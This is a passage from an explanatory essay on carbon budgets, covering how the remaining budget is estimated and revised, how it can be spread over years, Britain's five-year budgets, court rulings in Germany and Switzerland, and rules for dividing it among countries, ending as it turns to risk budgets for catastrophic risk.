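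Estimates of past emissions also change. In November 2026, the Global Carbon Project raised its estimates of fossil emissions in earlier years by about 0.3 billion tonnes a year, because new research found that cement reabsorbs less carbon dioxide than previously thought (Carbon Brief, *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026*, 2026). Over the five years that the formula subtracts, the increase totals about 1.5 billion tonnes, or two weeks of emissions.

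### What science supplies and what people choose

Scientists estimate the TCRE, the zero emissions commitment and the warming so far. Others choose the rest of the inputs, and the temperature limit has by far the largest effect of these. Raising the limit from 1.5 to 1.6 °C increases the budget for an even chance of staying within it from 130 to 320 billion tonnes. Each further tenth of a degree adds about 180 billion tonnes. Based on the TCRE alone, it would add 220, but warming from other gases offsets some of the increase.

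The Paris Agreement commits countries to holding warming "well below 2°C" and to pursuing efforts to limit it to 1.5°C, but it does not specify how likely success should be. Reading it as requiring an 83% chance of staying below 2°C gives a remaining budget of 690 billion tonnes, while accepting an even chance gives 1,050 billion. The gap is more than eight years of emissions, and no measurement could close it, because the two readings differ on how much risk is acceptable.

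The budget also depends, less obviously, on how warming is defined. Forster and colleagues count only the warming that people have caused, so that a natural warm spell does not shrink the budget. Observed warming over the same ten years was 1.26 °C, which is 0.02 °C higher than human-caused warming. Using the observed figure would remove 44 billion tonnes, a third of the budget for 1.5 °C. Human-caused warming is the more sensible measure because natural fluctuations pass, but a budget based on it cannot guarantee that observed warming stays below 1.5 °C in any given year.

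The remaining carbon dioxide budget depends on future emissions of other gases, including methane from farming, and the path assumed for them is partly a forecast and partly a policy choice. The published budgets assume that between 2020 and 2050 the world cuts methane emissions by about 50%, nitrous oxide by about 20% and sulphur dioxide, the main source of cooling aerosols, by about 80%. These are the middle values from scenarios in which the world moves towards net zero carbon dioxide. Forster and colleagues say the budget could be about 200 billion tonnes higher or lower, depending on how the cuts turn out. At the low end, the budget for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5 °C would be about 70 billion tonnes below zero.

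### Is the number usable?

Some researchers think these uncertainties make the budget a poor guide for policy. Glen Peters, of the CICERO climate research centre in Norway, made this case in a 2018 article, *Beyond carbon budgets*. One study at the time estimated that emissions could continue at the current rate for about twenty more years before warming reached 1.5 °C, while another implied that the budget had already run out. Peters thought both were defensible and that policymakers should stop expecting a single number.

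Oliver Geden, a German political scientist, has been more worried about how politicians use the budget. An upward revision gives a government a reason to wait, and a government that exceeds its budget can promise to remove the excess later. Warnings that time has nearly run out also lose force if scientists keep raising the estimate. Geden prefers net zero as the main target, because anyone can check whether a country's emissions are heading towards it.

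The events of 2025 and 2026 give this worry some support. The IGCC, the initiative behind Forster and colleagues' figures, tells policymakers that the budget is "nearly exhausted" and will last around three years at current emissions. The estimate is 130 billion tonnes, the same as a year earlier, when the budget was also about three years from running out.

Defenders of the budget accept that revisions can change the 1.5 °C figure a lot. *Assessing the size and uncertainty of remaining carbon budgets* (2023) notes that small changes in method cause large relative changes when so little is left, but concludes that newer data and checks increase confidence in the estimates. A revision of 100 billion tonnes equalled a fifth of the remaining budget in 2020 and would equal three-quarters of it now. It is less than 4% of the total budget for 1.5 °C, which includes past emissions, so scientists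 know that total fairly well despite the large uncertainty in what remains.

Scientists can explain revisions to the carbon budget because the formula keeps its terms separate. Anyone can see that aerosols reduced the budget by about 100 billion tonnes and that a change in estimated warming offset the emissions of 2025. Governments can plan around the budget more easily when they know why it changes. The same would be true of a budget for AI risk, which would be hard to defend if nobody could explain why the estimate had changed since last year.

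Carbon budgets are also a key rationale for Geden's preferred target, net zero, according to an article republished by Skeptical Science. Like any other single-year target, a net-zero date doesn't limit the total emitted before then, so someone still has to add up the tonnes.

The critics have the stronger case on 1.5 °C. The remaining budget is 130 billion tonnes, and the other gases alone make it uncertain by about 200 billion. The figure is precise enough to show that very little room remains, but a finance ministry cannot use it to decide how many power stations to close by 2029. The dispute may not matter much longer. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the UN Environment Programme called a temporary breach of 1.5 °C "inevitable", so the practical question for that limit is now how large the overshoot will be.

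The defenders have a stronger case at 2 °C. The two groups' central estimates for that limit differ by only 5 billion tonnes, and the same uncertainty of 200 billion tonnes is about a fifth of the budget. That is still large, but companies and governments routinely make long-term plans with worse information.

Whether budgets have caused delay is harder to establish, since governments have had many other reasons to put off cuts. Waiting because of the 2018 revision would have been a mistake in any case, because revisions since 2021 have already removed about 120 of the 300 billion tonnes it added. Peters still helps produce budget estimates, including those of 130 and 170 billion tonnes.

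## Dividing the budget among years

A carbon budget limits total emissions but does not set how much people emit in any one year. On a graph of yearly emissions against time, the total is the area under the line, and lines of very different shapes can have the same area under them.

### Paths with the same total

If emissions stayed at about 42 billion tonnes a year, the 130 billion tonnes left for 1.5 °C would last 3.1 years, and emissions would then have to stop immediately. The budget would last twice as long, 6.2 years, if emissions fell to zero in a straight line, because they would average half the current rate.

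Emissions could also fall by a fixed percentage each year. If people emit E in the first year and cut emissions by a fraction r every year after that, emissions never reach zero, but the total E + E(1 − r) + E(1 − r)² + … adds up to E/r. For a budget B, the required cut is therefore r = E/B. With E at 42 and B at 130, that is 32% a year.

The table repeats the calculation for the Global Carbon Project's 2 °C budget of 1,055 billion tonnes. It also shows how the results change if emissions stay at 42 billion tonnes a year before the cuts begin. The times are counted from the end of this delay.

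| Budget and delay | Left to emit (billion tonnes) | Constant emissions | Straight line to zero | Fixed yearly cut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 °C, no delay | 130 | 3.1 years | 6.2 years | 32% |
| 1.5 °C, one year | 88 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 48% |
| 2 °C, no delay | 1,055 | 25 years | 50 years | 4% |
| 2 °C, ten years | 635 | 15 years | 30 years | 7% |
| 2 °C, twenty years | 215 | 5 years | 10 years | 20% |

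The one-year delay has already happened, since emissions did not fall in 2026. For 2 °C, the first ten years of delay raise the required annual cut by less than three percentage points, and the next ten raise it by thirteen. After a delay of d years, the required cut is E/(B − Ed), where E is annual emissions and B is the budget, so it grows without limit as the budget runs out. The Global Carbon Project has since lowered its 2 °C budget to 1,035 billion tonnes, according to CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026), but this barely changes the results.

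For comparison, the largest yearly fall in fossil emissions since 1960 was 5.7%, in 2020, when Covid-19 shut down much of the world economy. Cutting emissions by 4% every year for decades would be hard but imaginable, whereas nobody has a plausible plan for annual cuts of 32%.

Reducing emissions in a straight line to net zero in 2050 would require cuts of about 1.7 billion tonnes every year, roughly as much as emissions fell in 2020, according to the Global Carbon Project's *Key Targets 2025* (2025). Total emissions over that period would be about 525 billion tonnes, which is low enough to limit warming to 1.7 °C but not to 1.5 °C.

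### The cheapest way to spend a fixed stock

Economists have studied how fast to use up a finite resource since at least 1931, when Harold Hotelling worked out how a mine owner should sell a fixed deposit of ore. The owner can sell a tonne today and invest the proceeds, or leave it in the ground and sell it later. The two choices are equally good only if the value of ore in the ground rises at the interest rate.

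The same reasoning applies to a carbon budget. Suppose avoiding one more tonne costs $100 today and will cost $110 next year, and the interest rate is 4%. A country could borrow $100, avoid an extra tonne now and emit an extra tonne next year. It would save $110 and repay $104, with total emissions unchanged. If next year's cost were $102, the country would do better to wait. No such swap saves money when the cost of the last tonne avoided, which is also the carbon price, rises by 4% a year.

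The starting price must then be just high enough for the budget to last until emissions reach zero. In an illustrative case, the budget is 1,055 billion tonnes, emissions would otherwise stay at 42 billion tonnes a year, and the cost of avoiding one more tonne rises in proportion to the share of emissions cut, reaching $700 when all emissions are cut. At 4% interest, the cheapest path starts with a price of about $110 and an immediate cut of 16%, and reaches zero after 46 years. At 2%, it starts at about $210 with a cut of 30%, and reaches zero after 60 years. A higher interest rate makes later cuts look cheaper, so emissions fall less at first and more steeply at the end.

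Hotelling's rule minimises the cost of cutting emissions but ignores the damage that warming does before it reaches the limit. If two paths have the same total emissions, the one with more early emissions warms the planet sooner. Simon Dietz and Frank Venmans included this damage in *Cumulative carbon emissions and economic policy* (2019). They also found that leading economic models had greatly exaggerated the delay between emissions and warming. Because the delay is short, cutting a tonne now prevents damage almost at once. When this damage is included, the carbon price has one part for it and another for the scarcity of the remaining budget, and only the scarcity part has to rise at the interest rate. For a given budget, the price should start higher than Hotelling's rule implies and rise more slowly.

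The illustration also has emissions falling by 16% or 30% on the first day, which is impossible because power stations and boilers last for decades. In *Optimal Climate Policy as if the Transition Matters* (2022), Emanuele Campiglio, Dietz and Venmans found that the cost of replacing such equipment quickly raises early carbon prices.

Uncertainty, by contrast, is a reason to start with a lower carbon price and raise it faster. Christian Gollier, a French economist, argues in *The cost-efficiency carbon pricing puzzle* that cutting emissions will probably cost most in futures where the economy has grown fast and people can best afford it. In his main calculation, the interest rate is about 1% and the carbon price rises by about 3.5% a year. But in the models that governments rely on, the price typically rises by more than 7% a year, so even by his calculation they leave too much of the emissions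 cutting for later.

### Britain's five-year budgets

Governments mostly set limits for particular periods rather than follow a price rule. Under the Climate Change Act 2008, Britain caps its net greenhouse gas emissions over five years at a time, so that one cold winter doesn't put the country in breach. Parliament approves each cap about twelve years before its period starts. The totals below, from the UK government's *Carbon Budgets*, are in millions of tonnes and include methane and other gases, converted to their carbon dioxide equivalent.

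| Period | Limit | Average per year | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2008–12 | 3,018 | 604 | 36 below |
| 2013–17 | 2,782 | 556 | 384 below |
| 2018–22 | 2,544 | 509 | 391 below |
| 2023–27 | 1,950 | 390 | On track |
| 2028–32 | 1,725 | 345 | |
| 2033–37 | 965 | 193 | |
| 2038–42 | 535 | 107 | |

The yearly average falls by 44% between the fifth budget and the sixth, and the real drop is larger because the sixth, unlike the fifth, includes international flights and shipping. Parliament set the fourth and fifth budgets when the goal for 2050 was an 80% cut. In 2019 it tightened the goal to net zero but did not revise those budgets. The Climate Change Committee's *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026), from the government's independent advisers, warns that merely meeting them would leave the country off course for the sixth.

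The *Climate Change Act 2008* allows ministers to move emissions between budget periods. They can borrow up to 1% of the next budget, which for the fifth budget is 17 million tonnes, or about two weeks of British emissions. They can also bank any surplus, however large, and add it to the next budget. In both cases they must first ask the committee for advice, but they don't have to follow it.

The committee opposed banking the third budget's surplus of 391 million tonnes, about a year's emissions, even though banking seems harmless if only the total matters. Gabbatiss (2024) reports in *UK emissions could rise by 15% if government uses ‘surplus’* that roughly half of the surplus came from an unexpectedly tight European cap on industrial emissions, and most of the rest from weak growth and the pandemic. Banking the whole surplus would have let emissions rise by up to 15% from their 2022 level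 without breaking the law.

I think most economists would say the committee was right about the incentive, because banking is supposed to reward early effort and there had been little. Refusing to bank the surplus also cancels it for good, which reduces the total that Britain may emit. Ministers had ignored similar advice in 2019 and carried forward 88 million tonnes from the second budget, which they turned out not to need. In 2024 ministers agreed to let the whole surplus lapse, according to the UK government's *UK overachieves another carbon emissions target and rejects rollover*.

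Parliament approved the seventh budget in June 2026. Argus Media's *UK to set in law GHG cuts of 87pc over 1990-2042* (2026) reports that the House of Commons passed it by 332 votes to 94, with the Conservatives and Reform UK opposed. The UK Parliament's *Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026) records that the House of Lords had approved it the day before, while also passing a motion of objection that could not block it. The order took effect on 26 June.

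In the Lords debate recorded in Hansard's *Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026), a former chairman of the committee said that the limits are set far enough in advance for the country to deal with them. An opponent of the order argued that no government should try to predict anything more than ten years ahead. Both have a point. Nobody knows what a heat pump will cost in 2040, but many of the boilers and factories built in the late 2020s will still be running then.

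### The German court and later freedom

Germany's 2019 climate law set yearly emissions limits up to 2030, when emissions had to be 55% below their 1990 level. It set no limits for later years, but required the government to draw them up in 2025. A group of mostly young people, some living in Bangladesh and Nepal, challenged the law in the Federal Constitutional Court.

The court's March 2021 ruling, summarised in the Federal Constitutional Court's *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021), starts from the constitution's duty to protect the natural foundations of life. The German parliament had made this duty specific by adopting the Paris temperature goal. That goal implies a global carbon budget, from which Germany's environmental advisory council had calculated a national share of 6.7 billion tonnes from 2020. The emissions allowed under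 the 2019 law would use up most of that share by 2030.

The judges did not strike down those limits. They considered the national figure too uncertain to serve as an exact legal test, and concluded that the overspending was not large enough to be unlawful. But they found the lack of adequate rules for the years after 2030 unconstitutional.

Almost everything people do still causes some emissions, so a ban on emitting restricts nearly every kind of freedom. If the budget is finite, each tonne the law permits today tightens the restrictions later. The court held that fundamental rights protect people against the state shifting that burden to the future, and that one generation may not use up much of the budget while making little effort to cut emissions if the next would then have to make drastic cuts. It gave parliament until the end of 2022 to specify the later reductions. Within months,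 parliament set a 65% cut for 2030 and moved the target date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045.

This argument holds whether the budget is 6 or 8 billion tonnes, as long as the budget is finite and people cannot easily take back their emissions. The court noted that carbon dioxide is unlikely to be removable in the foreseeable future. A budget can therefore be useful in law even when its size is too uncertain for planning.

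The ruling has not given individual companies their own budgets. In March 2026 Germany's highest civil court rejected a claim that carmakers were using up too much of the national budget. The court held that responsibility for future restrictions lies primarily with the legislator, according to Mondaq's *Climate policy*. Further complaints against the state were still pending in July 2026. The complainants' lawyers, Rechtsanwälte Günther (2026), describe the national budget as effectively empty.

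### After the budget runs out

After the world has used up its carbon budget for 1.5 °C, each further 220 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide still adds about 0.1 °C, the same as before. To bring the temperature back down, people must remove roughly as much carbon dioxide as they emitted beyond the budget. Exceeding a budget for catastrophic AI risk could not be reversed in this way, because people cannot undo a risk they have already taken.

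If emissions fell in a straight line from 2026 to net zero in 2040, they would total 315 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, 185 billion more than the budget. *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* (2024) estimates that people remove about 2.2 billion tonnes a year, almost all of it by planting and managing forests. Newer methods, such as machines that filter carbon dioxide from the air, remove about 1.3 million tonnes a year, less than a thousandth of the total.

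The UN Environment Programme now measures countries' pledges against a path that includes such a debt. Its October 2026 report, reposted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), describes the path with the lowest overshoot the agency still considers possible. On that path, warming would have a 66% chance of peaking no higher than 1.7 to 1.8 °C, and about a 50% chance of being back at 1.5 °C or below by 2100. Greenhouse gas emissions would have to fall 45% from their 2025 level by 2035. The new national pledges would cut them by 11 to 15% if countries carried them out in full.

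On current policies, warming would reach 2.7 °C in 2100, according to Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026). Lowering that to 1.5 °C through carbon dioxide removal alone would mean removing about 2,700 billion tonnes, roughly everything people have emitted since 1850. Warming may not stay proportional to cumulative emissions during so large a reversal, but the estimate explains why the group calls this an "irrecoverable overshoot".

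Lower temperatures would not undo all the effects of an overshoot. The IPCC's 2021 report states with high confidence that sustained net removal of carbon dioxide would gradually reverse the surface warming it caused, but that sea level would take centuries to millennia to start falling, even with large removals. Thawed permafrost would not quickly regain its lost carbon, and extinct species would not return. Carl-Friedrich Schleussner and colleagues add in *Overconfidence in climate overshoot* (2024) that the amount of removal needed is uncertain. If the climate proves more sensitive than expected, or warming continues after net zero, bringing temperatures down as planned might require several hundred billion tonnes of extra removal, and they doubt that this much will be available.

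Kevin Anderson and Glen Peters called reliance on future removal "an unjust and high-stakes gamble" in *The trouble with negative emissions* (2016). If the technology fails, people who emitted carbon dioxide on the promise of removing it later will leave their successors to live with the heat. Supporters of removal answer that some emissions, such as those from farming and aviation, will be very hard to eliminate, and that the world cannot return to 1.5 °C without removal.

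Exceeding a carbon budget and removing the excess later, known as overshoot, is a problem because it counts removal before it has happened. Economic models that allow overshoot tend to produce it, because discounting makes removing a tonne of carbon dioxide in 2080 look very cheap today. Johannes Emmerling and colleagues tested this in *The role of the discount rate for emission pathways and negative emissions* (2019), with a budget of 1,000 billion tonnes. At a discount rate of 5%, the cheapest path exceeded the budget by 46% before removal brought the total back down. At 2%, it exceeded the budget by only 16%, so much of the apparent need for removal came from the choice of discount rate.

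In *Beyond "Net-Zero"* (2019), Duncan McLaren and colleagues proposed a partial remedy of separate targets for cutting emissions and for removing carbon dioxide, so that a promise of one cannot excuse a failure in the other. Britain's budgets count the two together. Under the government's plan for 2031 to 2037, engineered removals would supply 17% of the reductions, which relies on the future much more than the 1% that ministers may openly borrow. The Climate Change Committee criticises the plan for lacking detail on how the removals will be achieved.

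## Dividing the budget among countries

A tonne of carbon dioxide uses up the same amount of the budget wherever people emit it, so governments have to decide how to divide what remains on grounds of fairness, cost or bargaining power. They have not agreed on a division after more than thirty years of climate negotiations.

### Four countries, four divisions

Each country's share depends heavily on the rule used to divide the budget. *Estimating countries’ additional carbon accountability for closing the mitigation gap* (Hahn, Morfeldt and colleagues, 2024) puts the remaining budget for a 50% chance of staying below 1.5 °C at 225 billion tonnes of fossil carbon dioxide from the start of 2023. The world has since emitted roughly two-thirds of that. In 2022, the United States emitted about 5.1 of the world's 37 billion tonnes, China 11.4, India 2.8 and Ethiopia 0.02. Between 2023 and 2070,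 the United States will have on average 3.9% of the world's people, China 13.9%, India 17.2% and Ethiopia 2.2%.

The table shows four ways to divide the 225 billion tonnes. The last column shows what each country would emit by 2070 if it met the targets it had announced when Hahn and colleagues did their study. All figures are in billion tonnes.

| Country | By current emissions | Halfway | Equal per person | Equal per person since 1990 | Planned |
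| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 31 | 20 | 9 | −130 | 63 |
| China | 69 | 50 | 31 | 6 | 246 |
| India | 17 | 28 | 39 | 162 | 92 |
| Ethiopia | 0.1 | 2.5 | 4.8 | 17 | 0.3 |

Analysts call the division by current emissions grandfathering. Every country has to cut by the same percentage, starting from the power stations, houses and factories it already has. The best case for it rests on acquired rights, the idea that long use creates a claim, as it often does with water or fishing grounds. The obvious objection is that heavy use is what caused the problem. In the table, each American gets more than a hundred times as much as each Ethiopian. (A budget for AI risk shared this way would favour whichever developers already run the riskiest systems.)

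The argument for equal shares per person is that nobody made the atmosphere, so nobody has a better claim to it than anyone else. Germany's advisory council on global change (WBGU) took this view in *Solving the climate dilemma* (2009). According to Godoy's *CLIMATE CHANGE* (2009), the council's proposal allowed each person 110 tonnes over four decades, or less than 3 tonnes a year. Americans were then emitting about 18 tonnes a year each, and at that rate would have used up their allowance in about six years.

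The council based its shares on current population, so a country could not enlarge its budget by growing its population. The climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf, quoted in Inside Climate News' *German Climate Council Proposes ‘Budget Approach’ to Global Emissions*, defended this choice by saying that countries with fast-growing populations would get less per person, "just as they have to make do with less land per capita". A more serious objection is that equal shares from today ignore past emissions, so a country that has burned coal for two centuries gets the same allowance per person as one that has barely started.

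Equal cumulative shares per person answer that objection by counting what each country has already emitted:

Bᵢ = pᵢB − (Eᵢ − qᵢE)

B is the world's remaining budget and pᵢ is the country's share of future population. Eᵢ and E are the emissions of the country and of the world since a chosen start year, and qᵢ is the country's share of population over those years. The bracket is the country's carbon debt, or a credit if it is negative. From 1990 to 2022 the United States accumulated a debt of 139 billion tonnes and India a credit of 123 billion. The American share is therefore about 9 − 139 = −130 billion tonnes.

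Defenders of counting past emissions against a country's share point out that industrial countries grew rich by using up carbon budget that others now need. Critics reply that many of the people responsible are dead, and that the earlier ones could not have known their emissions were harmful. Some analysts compromise by discounting older emissions. Van den Berg and colleagues (2019), in *Implications of various effort-sharing approaches for national carbon budgets and emission pathways*, use discount rates of 1.6 to 2.8% a year, on the grounds that older technology emitted more carbon for the same output and that some of the carbon dioxide emitted in the past has since left the atmosphere.

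Dividing by ability to pay is based on income instead of history. In van den Berg's version, each country cuts its emissions from a forecast that assumes no climate policy, and richer countries make larger percentage cuts. The percentage is proportional to the cube root of income per person, so a country with twice the average income cuts 26% more than average. If the average country has to halve its emissions, a country with four times the average income, roughly like the United States, would cut by about 79%, and one with an eighth of the average, roughly like Ethiopia, would cut by 25%.

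The rule is appealing because a cost that would ruin a poor household barely troubles a rich one. But it gives more to countries whose emissions would otherwise have grown most, regardless of who caused the warming so far. Its results also depend on how analysts compare incomes. India's budget is 40 billion tonnes larger if they use market exchange rates than if they adjust for local prices.

### Meeting halfway

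Gradual convergence starts from current emissions and moves towards equal shares per person. Raupach, Davis and colleagues (2014), in *Sharing a quota on cumulative carbon emissions*, reduced the idea to one line:

s = (1 − w) f/F + w p/P

Here s is a country's share of the budget, f/F its share of world emissions, and p/P its share of world population. Setting w to 0 gives grandfathering, 1 gives equal shares, and one-half gives the "halfway" column in the table.

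Raupach and colleagues applied the formula to ten regions, using a budget of 1,400 billion tonnes from 2013 onward for an even chance of staying below 2 °C. They calculated how fast each region's emissions would eventually have to fall, given that emissions in many places were still growing. With equal shares, the required cut ranged from 1.4% a year in Africa to more than 15% in North America. With w at one-half, North America had to cut about 30% faster than under grandfathering, and Africa about 70% more slowly. Africa emits so little that a small part of other regions' shares makes a large difference to it. They conclude that a blend of the two rules is the most viable option.

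If analysts start each new convergence calculation from present emissions, a country that has missed its last target begins from a higher level and gets a larger allowance. Robiou du Pont, Dekker and colleagues (2025) show in *Effect of discontinuous fair-share emissions allocations immediately based on equity* that such calculations reward past inaction more with every update. They propose applying the fair share from the first day, even though this may set a country's allowance far below its actual emissions.

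### Start years, imports and negative shares

Counting past emissions requires choosing a start date. The usual choices are 1850, for the industrial revolution, and 1990, when the IPCC's first report made it hard to claim ignorance. Hahn and colleagues tested how the start date affects the amount each country would have to cut or remove beyond its own targets. Moving the start from 1990 back to 1960 raised the American figure by 49% and the European Union's by 65%, and lowered China's by 97%. Ignoring past emissions altogether lowered the American figure by 68% and raised China's by 42%.

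Counting emissions from an earlier date does not always shrink a rich country's share. *Tracking country-level mitigation progress using NGHGI-consistent carbon budgets* (Weber, Brunner and Knutti, 2026) calculates shares for 197 countries and other parties to the UN climate convention under a wide range of rules. Almost every rule gives Switzerland less than it plans to emit, but counting from 1850 gives it more. Switzerland cleared little forest between 1850 and 1950 compared with the rest of the world, which gave it a credit. The credit disappears if the calculation counts only fossil emissions.

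The choice between production and consumption accounting matters less for most large countries. Production accounting assigns the emissions from a Chinese steel mill to China, while consumption accounting assigns them to whoever buys the goods made with the steel. Raupach and colleagues report that consumption accounting lowered the recent emissions of exporters such as China by up to 20%, but hardly changed how fast countries had to cut. However, Weber and colleagues found that it substantially shrank the budgets of Switzerland, Sweden and Singapore, which are small, rich importers.

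Some rich countries' shares are negative because their debts have grown while the world's remaining budget has shrunk. The American debt since 1990 is larger than the 130 billion tonnes that Forster and colleagues estimate the whole world had left at the start of 2026. Using five rules that count emissions or income since 1990, Weber and colleagues calculate that the American share for 1.5 °C turned negative around 2000. They project that between 64 and 85 countries had exceeded their shares by 2025. Nigeria still had a positive share in 2022 under every rule they tried.

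A country with a negative share has to remove carbon dioxide from the air or pay for cuts elsewhere. In *Using net-zero carbon debt to track climate overshoot responsibility*, Pelz, Ganti and colleagues (2025) argue that countries should keep counting these debts after the global budget runs out. Using equal shares since 1990, they estimate that North America would owe about 201 billion tonnes even if it reached net zero by 2050, and eastern Asia about 101 billion. Southern Asia and sub-Saharan Africa would owe nothing this century. Rules that ignore past emissions give odd results once the budget has run out. For example, if governments divided the world's excess emissions equally among everyone alive, an Ethiopian would owe as much as an American.

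A single country's share can differ by hundreds of billions of tonnes depending on the rule. Van den Berg's study surveyed researchers from several countries on how to set up each rule and used the most common answers as defaults. With a global budget of about 1,000 billion tonnes from 2011, the American share ranged from 160 billion tonnes under grandfathering to less than −300 billion under a rule that combines income with past emissions. The low figure is partly an artefact of freezing each country's income and responsibility score after 2030. A version that let the burden shift after 2030 gave −150 billion, still 310 billion tonnes below the share under grandfathering.

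Better science would not close that gap. Dekker, Hof and colleagues (2025) used a statistical method to split the variation in results among its causes in *Navigating the black box of fair national emissions targets*. They found that judgements about fairness substantially affected how much each country may emit in the near term, and that the temperature target and assumptions about other gases became the main influences only later.

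### What the Paris Agreement leaves open

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emissions targets that varied among developed countries. The Paris Agreement of 2015 replaced them with targets that every country sets for itself (Pelz 2025, Environmental Research Letters). The agreement addresses fairness by calling on countries to act according to their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities, in the light of different national circumstances". But it doesn't specify how to measure responsibility or capability, or how to weigh one against the other.

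Governments deliberately left a formula for dividing the budget out of the agreement. Weber and colleagues note that attempts to agree on one at the annual climate conferences have failed because countries do not want others to prescribe their policies. A formula would also have made clear which countries lost out, and those countries could have refused to sign. Leaving the division open brought almost every country into the agreement, but nothing in it ensures that the national targets add up to the global one.

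In the table, the United States and China get the most under grandfathering, with 31 and 69 billion tonnes. India and Ethiopia get the most when the division counts past emissions, with 162 and 17 billion. If each country chose the rule that favors it, these four claims would total 279 billion tonnes. That is more than the 225 billion budget for the whole world, though the four countries have only 37% of the world's people. Each country could defend its claim with a principle that serious people hold.

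Actual plans exceed the budget by even more. Hahn and colleagues calculated that countries would emit 801 billion tonnes between 2023 and 2070 if they all met their targets, about three and a half times the remaining budget. Actual emissions may be higher, since many countries have no credible plan for meeting their targets and the United States has since left the agreement. About 56% of national pledges discuss fairness, but they draw on different principles. *A principle-based framework to determine countries’ fair warming contributions* adds that countries seldom account for their full historical responsibility.

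Poor and middle-income countries sometimes claim large shares of the budget. China plans to emit 189 tonnes per person, more than any G7 member, including the United States at 170 tonnes. The target date for net zero explains much of the difference. If two countries start from the same emissions and cut them in a straight line, the one that reaches net zero in 2070 emits 71% more in total than the one that reaches it in 2050.

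Economists' standard model for claims that exceed what is available is bankruptcy. *Integrating Proportionality and Egalitarianism in Claims Problems* (2026) treats the carbon budget as the estate and countries' projected emissions as the creditors' claims. In its scheme, each country first receives a guaranteed minimum, and the rest is divided in proportion to the remaining claims. Without the minimum, each country would get 28% of its projected emissions, or about 18 billion tonnes for the United States and 0.09 billion for Ethiopia. The minimum protects Ethiopia, but the bankruptcy analogy is flawed because a country can raise its claim by planning to emit more, whereas a bankrupt firm's creditors have to prove their debts.

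Countries and climate scientists count emissions differently. Growing forests absorb extra carbon dioxide partly because there is more of it in the air. Scientists treat this uptake as natural, but governments take credit for much of it when the forests are on land they classify as managed. National inventories also leave international flights and shipping out of their totals. Weber and colleagues estimate that the forest difference alone is 5 to 7 billion tonnes a year. Correcting for both forests and international transport roughly halved the 1.5 °C budget that countries could share in 2024, to 109 billion tonnes. Because of these differences, warming would continue if the world reached net zero only by the governments' method of counting.

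### Are all the rules legitimate?

Studies that compare many rules can make each one seem reasonable. Sivan Kartha, Kate Dooley and their co-authors criticised this practice in papers published in 2018 and 2021. They argue that grandfathering has almost no support among moral philosophers, so listing it beside equal shares already favours rich countries, and that averaging all the rules' results makes this bias harder to see. Weber and colleagues also call grandfathering ethically problematic and inconsistent with the UN climate convention, although they include it in their data.

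The usual reply is that a division has to be feasible. Raupach and colleagues consider emissions cuts of more than 15% a year prohibitive for developed countries, and van den Berg and colleagues concede that some of their results clearly cannot be achieved through domestic cuts. If a fair share requires the United States to have stopped emitting decades ago, it is hard to see how an American government could act on it.

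A country that can't cut its own emissions fast enough could pay for cuts elsewhere. In the table, equal shares since 1990 would give Ethiopia 17 billion tonnes. It plans to use 0.3 billion and could sell much of the rest. Feasibility limits how fast a country can close its own power stations, but it doesn't settle who should bear the cost. Kartha and Dooley have the better argument here, and a study that builds feasibility into its definition of fairness confuses these two questions.

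Dekker and colleagues estimate that fair shares would require international payments of $0.5 trillion to $7.4 trillion in 2030. In 2014, Raupach and colleagues thought it an open question whether large-scale payments could happen at all, and nothing since then has given much reason for confidence. Without the payments, fair shares can still show which countries are doing too little, but they cannot keep total emissions within the budget.

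### National shares in court

Courts have begun to ask governments what they think their share is. The German constitutional court used a national budget as a rough guide. Later, in April 2024, the European Court of Human Rights found that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life, partly because it had not set quantified limits on its emissions "through a carbon budget or otherwise", as quoted in International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human Rights, 2024)*. The case was brought by KlimaSeniorinnen, an association of older Swiss women who argued that weak climate policy exposed them to dangerous heat.

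Switzerland had told the court that no established method existed for working out a country's budget. There is indeed no established rule for sharing the global budget, but the judges did not accept this as a reason for having no figure. The judgment discusses an estimate of 440 million tonnes from 2020, which is Switzerland's share of the world's population, about 0.11%, applied to the IPCC's 400 billion tonnes for a two-in-three chance of staying below 1.5 °C. Weber and colleagues reduced the estimate to 300 million by counting tonnes as governments do, and then to 60 million by using a newer estimate of the global budget. Switzerland's targets imply emissions of about seven times that last figure.

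The judgment let Switzerland choose its own measures, supervised by the Committee of Ministers, which represents the Council of Europe's member governments. At its first review, in 2025, the committee noted an initial Swiss carbon budget "with interest" but asked for more information on the method, Swissinfo reported. In September 2025 it invited Switzerland to consider an independent climate council. KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz (2025) complained that the committee had stopped insisting on a budget for 1.5 °C. On 30 September 2026, the Swiss government declined to set up the council. *Death by a Thousand Cuts* (Boillet and Blattner, 2026) describes the refusal as part of a pattern of resistance.

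On 4 December 2026, more than two and a half years after the judgment, the committee asked Switzerland to clarify how it intends to comply. Ticinonews' *Il Consiglio d'Europa sollecita Berna dopo la condanna della CEDU* (2026) reports that the committee sees a risk that Switzerland will miss its 2030 target under current plans, though it welcomed an outside review that the government has commissioned. The committee will return to the case by December 2027, according to Blick's *«Aînées pour le climat»* (2026).

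In an advisory opinion of July 2025, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, held that no country has unlimited discretion over its Paris target. Such opinions do not bind governments, but national courts take them seriously. Each target must reflect the country's highest possible ambition, and together the targets must be capable of meeting the temperature goal, which the court took to be 1.5 °C. A country's legal obligations also depend on its past emissions and its level of development. The sharing rules try to measure these same considerations, but the court did not say how much weight each should have.

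Judges may often be able to decide a case without choosing a rule, because a country's plans may exceed its share under every defensible rule. Switzerland comes close to this at 1.5 °C, where its plans fail every test that Weber and colleagues applied to fossil emissions. For a two-in-three chance of staying below 2 °C, its plans pass under equal shares per person but fail under rules based on income or consumption, so a court would have to choose a rule.

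## How probabilities of catastrophe add up

Governments can divide a carbon budget among years and countries because tonnes of emissions can be added together. Probabilities can't simply be added, because two activities that each have a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe would then have a combined chance of 120%. A risk budget, which caps the total probability of catastrophe over a whole period or programme, therefore needs a unit that can be added.

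### Turning probabilities into a sum

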